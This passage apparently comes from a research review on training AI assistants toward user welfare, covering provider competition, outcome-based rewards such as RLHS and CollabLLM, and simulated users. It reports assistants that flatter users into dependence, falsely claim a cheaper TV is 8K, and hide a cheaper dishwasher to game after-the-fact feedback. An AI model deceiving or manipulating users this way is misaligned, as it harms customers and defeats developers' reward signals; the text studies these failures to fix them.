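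By their own accounts, providers have different objectives. Engagement was an explicit goal for Meta's AI characters, while OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Long-term satisfaction sounds closer to welfare, but much depends on how a company measures it. If the company counts returning users, an assistant can score well by making people dependent on it. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models increased dependence. Outsiders can't check how much weight training gives any of these goals. Meta at least describes tests that match its stated goal, whereas OpenAI's promise concerned what it would do in future.

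### How competition could protect the user

If users can leave for a better assistant, a provider may have to serve them well whatever its own interests are. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this that doesn't require any provider to share the user's goals.

In the simplest version of their model, each provider commits to a way of answering. The user evaluates all the assistants, chooses the one that will serve her best on average, and acts on what it tells her. Every provider cares about what she does, even if she uses a rival's assistant. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility from action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ the utility of provider $i$. The theorem requires weights $w_i\ge 0$ that sum to one, and a constant $c$, such that

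$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

If some weighted average of the providers' interests matches the user's interests to within ε, apart from a constant, then the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her, minus 2ε, in any Nash equilibrium among the providers.

Suppose two laptop makers each offer an assistant. One maker sells a light laptop and the other a powerful one. As before, there is a 60% chance that the student needs the light laptop and a 40% chance that she needs the powerful one, and the right machine is worth 1 to her. Each maker values her result as much as she does, but also gains 1.5 if she buys its machine, so it always prefers to make the sale. Since she buys exactly one laptop, the average of the makers' utilities is her own utility plus 0.75, and the condition holds exactly, with ε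 = 0.

| | Student | Maker of the light laptop | Maker of the powerful laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither assistant is informative, so she buys the light laptop | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| She uses an honest assistant | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The first row can't be an equilibrium. If the maker of the powerful laptop makes its assistant honest, the student switches to that assistant, and the maker's payoff rises from 0.6 to 1.6. Once both assistants are honest, neither maker can gain by changing its assistant, because the student would use the other one.

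The general proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user got less than the theorem guarantees. Any provider could then attract her by offering the assistant that is best for her, and the result would be the same whichever provider did so. In equilibrium no provider gains from making that change, so the result can't raise the weighted average of their utilities. That average matches the user's utility to within ε, so the result can be at most 2ε better for her than the equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption.

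The condition fails when providers share a bias. If whichever maker sold her the laptop also gained 0.3 from selling her a warranty, no weighting would cancel that gain. With equal weights, the makers' average utility would be 0.15 higher whenever she bought the warranty. The smallest possible ε would be 0.075, and the guarantee would allow her to lose 0.15. The same problem arises if every provider earns more when users keep chatting. Competition might then correct the biases that differ between providers but not this shared one.

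Collina and colleagues tested how easily a weighted average can match someone's judgements. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then rate them again under 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best weighted average of the reworded versions had about half the squared error of the best single version. With real people's film ratings as the target, the error fell by about 70%. However, companies in the same business may share commercial interests, whereas rewordings of one prompt tend to differ in scattered ways.

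### When users can't compare or switch

The proof depends on the user noticing a better assistant and switching to it. If the student can't tell that the second maker's assistant has become honest, or can't switch, that maker gains nothing from honesty. The student keeps buying the light laptop and gets 0.6. If she chooses an assistant by how much she enjoys its answers, providers compete to give enjoyable answers, and a flattering assistant may win.

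Consulting several assistants doesn't solve this if their providers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who values a right verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1, when two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer each advise her as if no one else did. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without further information. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, which is just accurate enough for her to acquit. Although her utility is the sum of theirs, she averages 1.67 instead of the 2 she would get if every verdict were right, which is no better than ignoring both and convicting everyone.

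Some customers seem to choose on quality. *State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models. It found that demand responds little to price and that expensive models remain heavily used. But developers can test models on their own tasks more easily than a student can test laptop advice, and even developers may misjudge the quality of the models they choose.

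Competition also becomes less reliable when users want different things. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), proves that a similar guarantee holds for every user if providers can tailor their assistants to each one. The benchmark is then an aligned assistant that knows only what all the providers know. If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, there can be equilibria in which no user learns anything useful. A provider may withhold information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. A stronger condition, that some providers' interests are weighted combinations of their users' interests, restores the guarantee in some cases.

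Both papers assume that users draw the right conclusions from what an assistant tells them and that providers reach an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute. They also assume that each provider fixes its assistant's behaviour before users choose. A provider that can change the model after the student has subscribed has less reason to keep serving her well.

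## Can rewards based on later outcomes track welfare better?

A rater who compares two finished answers has to guess what each would lead to. A developer can instead let the consequences play out, at least in simulation, and reward the answer for those. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the assistant's next message and $f$ everything that follows, the reward becomes

$$r(h,y)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h,y,f)\big].$$

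$R$ scores a whole episode, and the formula averages that score over the ways the episode might continue. A clarifying question therefore gets credit for the better answer that follows it. To use the formula, a developer has to decide how far ahead to look, who or what plays the user, and what counts as success.

### Crediting a question with the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, look one exchange ahead. They used factual questions that several annotators had answered, sometimes differently, and treated each distinct answer as what a different user wanted. For a request with $k$ such users, they label the training data as follows:

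1. The assistant proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a model trained to imitate users writes each user's reply.
3. The assistant gives a new answer after each reply.
4. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, $\frac1k\sum_i\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$. The direct answer's score is the share it satisfies straight away.
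5. The option with the higher score wins the comparison, and ties go to the direct answer.

They then train the assistant on these comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which favours the winning answers without using a separate reward model.

If 60% of students want a light laptop and 40% a powerful one, recommending the light one scores 0.6 and asking a good question first scores 1. But the scoring discourages questions only by breaking ties in favour of recommending directly. A question that helps one student in a hundred would therefore score higher than a direct recommendation, even though the other 99 would have to reply without benefiting.

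Zhang and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The scores are F1 scores, which fall when the assistant misses answers that users wanted or gives wrong ones.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
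| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Looking one exchange ahead scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. When the assistant could choose whether to ask, it asked a question in about 56–61% of cases and lost much of the gain. It had learned a lot about what to ask but little about when to ask. With Llama 2, it scored 24.3, while asking equally often but at random would have scored 23.4.

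Even the larger gains may be partly an artefact of using simulated users who already knew the answer. The lead over the ordinary reward model averaged 7 points on the 788 test questions with only one accepted answer, where there was nothing to clarify, compared with 3.5 points on the ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. But although a simulated user's reply counted as a failure in testing if it contained the answer word for word, it could still hint at the answer. Training may have favoured questions that draw out such hints, which a real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give.

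The method also needs a right answer to check against. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out that subjective descriptions such as "original" have no right answer, and that what is ambiguous to one person may be clear to another.

### Counting the user's effort

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and charge for the user's effort. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal, such as an article she would be happy with, who starts with vague requests. For each candidate reply, the simulation continues the conversation for up to two more turns, does this three times, and averages the reward

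$$R=S-\min(\lambda T,\,1)+E.$$

$S$ measures success at the task, for example whether the final code passes its tests. $T$ is the number of tokens the user reads and writes. $E$ is an LLM judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how engaging and interactive the assistant is. For code and mathematics, λ is 0.0005.

Suppose a direct laptop recommendation takes 400 tokens and is right 60% of the time. Without $E$, its reward is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If a question, a reply and a recommendation take 500 tokens and always lead to the right laptop, the question's reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A reward based only on the assistant's first message would give the question no credit for task success.

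However, the length penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and the untrained model alone wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per mathematics conversation.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to be proactive. These results come from simulated users:

| | Untrained | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
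| Code tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens written per mathematics conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Interactivity when editing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline 18.5% gain in task performance is relative to the prompted model and corresponds to 2 to 4 points here. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward included an LLM judge's score for interactivity.

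They also ran a trial with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. People using CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one. Sessions averaged 28 minutes, so the saving over the untrained model was roughly three minutes. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the trial can't show whether someone in a hurry could have stopped sooner. Wu and colleagues also report a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. Participants rated the quality of their own documents. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

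Results from a test on questions about short stories fit that complaint. CollabLLM, trained only on coding conversations, asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the training helps overall only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

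### Asking for feedback after the purchase

Many answers matter mostly because of what the user does after the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects feedback after the user has acted and seen a simulated result.

In one of their test cases, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. One 8K set costs $1,438. Another set costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't specified. An honest assistant recommends the first, while a misleading one claims that the cheaper set is also 8K. Suppose the cheaper set turns out not to be 8K, and the customer values an 8K set at $1,600 and any other at $600.

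| | Honest assistant | Misleading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $1,438 | $1,010 |
| Gain the customer expects before delivery | $162 | $590 |
| Gain after delivery | $162 | −$410 |

If $200 corresponds to one point in the Bradley–Terry formula, the customer prefers the misleading assistant 89% of the time before delivery and 5% afterwards.

Liang and colleagues express the difference as two averages. Let $s$ be the facts about the products, $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $U(s,z)$ the value she gets by acting on it:

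$$V_{\text{before}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{after}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

In the first, $s$ follows the customer's beliefs, $b$, so the assistant can raise the value by making her too optimistic. In the second, $s$ comes from a separate model of the world, $P$, which doesn't take the conversation as input, so the assistant can raise the value only by changing what she does.

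Liang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B play a customer who consulted two shops' assistants, decided what to buy from each, learned whether each purchase met her requirement, and then said which shop had served her better. They collected 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. As a baseline, they trained another model on preferences given before the outcome.

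They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each made one hypothetical purchasing decision. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

| | Trained on feedback before the outcome | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
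| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings could not have told the two assistants apart, even though people who used the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

The gap may be smaller in real shops, because participants in the experiment could ask only about the price and the feature they needed, received prewritten replies, and had no other way to check a claim. The simulated customers used in training had the same limits. The experiment therefore applies best to people who depend entirely on what the assistant tells them. The simulation was fairly realistic within that setting. In a separate check of ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the simulated customer always preferred the same shop as the majority.

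The effects also spread beyond shopping. On tests of hallucination (stating false information as fact), a model trained on later feedback about shopping had an average accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the untrained model and 0.43 for a model trained on immediate feedback.

### How an outcome measure can be gamed

Feedback given after the fact covers only the part of the outcome that the rater sees. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had them, but the assistant trained on later feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, since its racks were adjustable and he never learned that he had overpaid by $180.

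This happened because the training revealed facts only about the product the customer bought. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing everything about all the options, which would expose this trick. Outside a simulation, though, people seldom learn much about the options they didn't choose.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

All three methods get their training signal from simulated users, so an assistant may learn habits that work only on them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulated user. One copy was trained with a language model told to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was trained with a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to ChatGPT. Two LLM judges, given the user's goal,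 scored each whole conversation.

They then followed the CollabLLM study's protocol with 283 people, who compared two assistants side by side while writing a document.

| Assistant | Score with the role-played user | Score with the user model based on real messages | Win rate against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
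| Trained with the model based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score by 20 points when tested with that user and by 12 with the more realistic one, but people didn't like the trained assistant any more than the untrained one. Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly help either. Role-played users tend to be cooperative and write well-structured messages, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

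This result makes success with role-played users weak evidence of a benefit to people, but it doesn't overturn the CollabLLM trial, which used a different assistant and reward. The better result, 58.1%, measures only approval, because participants picked the reply they preferred at each turn. Some of them also found that assistant's replies too long.

A simulator can also represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were least like speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. An assistant trained on such simulations might learn to serve some groups less well,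 and tests with the same simulator wouldn't detect this.

A simulated user can follow its instructions well without behaving like a real person. *UserProxyBench* (2026) measures how reliably simulated users keep to their assigned role, and treats resemblance to people as a separate matter. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists wordiness, drifting out of role and inconsistent goals among simulated users' common faults. It also cites a study in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did on mathematics tutoring and document writing. But a simulator that ranks already trained assistants well may still be a poor source of reward, because training pushes an assistant towards whatever the simulator wrongly favours.

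### When the outcome arrives late

Simulations that cover two more turns or one purchase leave out most of what happens to a laptop that lasts for years. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on what a rater can miss. If each period's value lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each later period counts γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after $N$ further periods changes the difference in value between two options by at most

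$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose each month with the laptop is worth between 0 and 1 and counts 5% less than the month before, so the total can't exceed 20. After three months, the remaining months could still change the comparison by up to about 17, which falls to about 3 after three years.

Waiting to measure an outcome gives many other things time to affect it, which makes the assistant's effect harder to detect. Suppose better recommendations raise the share of students who are happy with their laptop a year later from 60% to 65%. A developer would need about 1,500 students for each version of the assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. If the same recommendations raised the thumbs-up rate from 60% to 80%, about 80 students per version would be enough. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore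 drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful and immediate.

Even when the final outcome is known, the developer has to work out which of the assistant's messages contributed to it. *RELACE* (2026) describes one method for AI agents. After a task ends, it adds the outcome to the context of each earlier step and measures how this changes the probability that the model assigns to the action it took. An action that becomes much more likely given the outcome presumably contributed more to it. The method can only divide credit for an outcome that someone has recorded, so it doesn't help if nobody finds out whether the student liked her laptop.

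### What people can do later, and how they feel

For someone trying to learn, a good outcome includes what she can do without the assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 139 people playing Connect Four and 111 playing Othello. Each person solved one puzzle with an AI assistant available, then one or two similar puzzles alone. People who thought aloud to the assistant tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). People also tended to do better alone if the assistant had explained the position (0.23) and worse if it had supplied the next move (−0.24).

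People who reason well may simply think aloud more, so these correlations don't show that thinking aloud helps. The researchers measured some signs of skill before the assistant became available, but other differences, such as motivation, could still explain part of the link. They also cite Bastani and others, who found that unrestricted access to a language model improved performance during practice but reduced it afterwards, and that an assistant designed for teaching avoided much of this harm.

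If thinking aloud does help, CollabLLM's reward could work against learning, because it counts every token the user writes as a burden. A student probably wants to type as little as possible when buying a laptop, but may benefit from explaining her reasoning when learning to program. A developer can't choose the right outcome measure without knowing whether she wants to save effort or to learn. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks with them and one that challenges them. They propose this as part of an optional mode that providers would train and judge on long-term well-being.

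Reported well-being is also a flawed reward, because an assistant could raise its score by driving unhappy users away. Suppose half of an assistant's users would rate their lives 8 out of 10 and the other half would rate theirs 4, so the true average is 6. If 80% of the first group answer the survey but only 40% of the second, the reported average is 6.7.

Following people over time can show whether a change came before or after they started using an assistant, but not necessarily what caused it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who becomes more isolated. The assistant may have contributed to her isolation, she may have turned to it because she was already isolated, or both. Her later requests may also reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so the preferences they suggest may partly result from using it.

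Random assignment can separate these explanations. A provider could give two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen users and survey everyone months later, including those who had stopped using it. The length of the follow-up matters. Li, Jiang and Liu cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness in the moment during a week of use, but the randomised trials of longer use described earlier found no lasting benefit.

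Average well-being, like average approval, can hide serious harm to a minority of users. To detect such harm, the provider would have to examine results for subgroups of users. It should choose the subgroups in advance, because testing enough of them will produce some apparent harms by chance.
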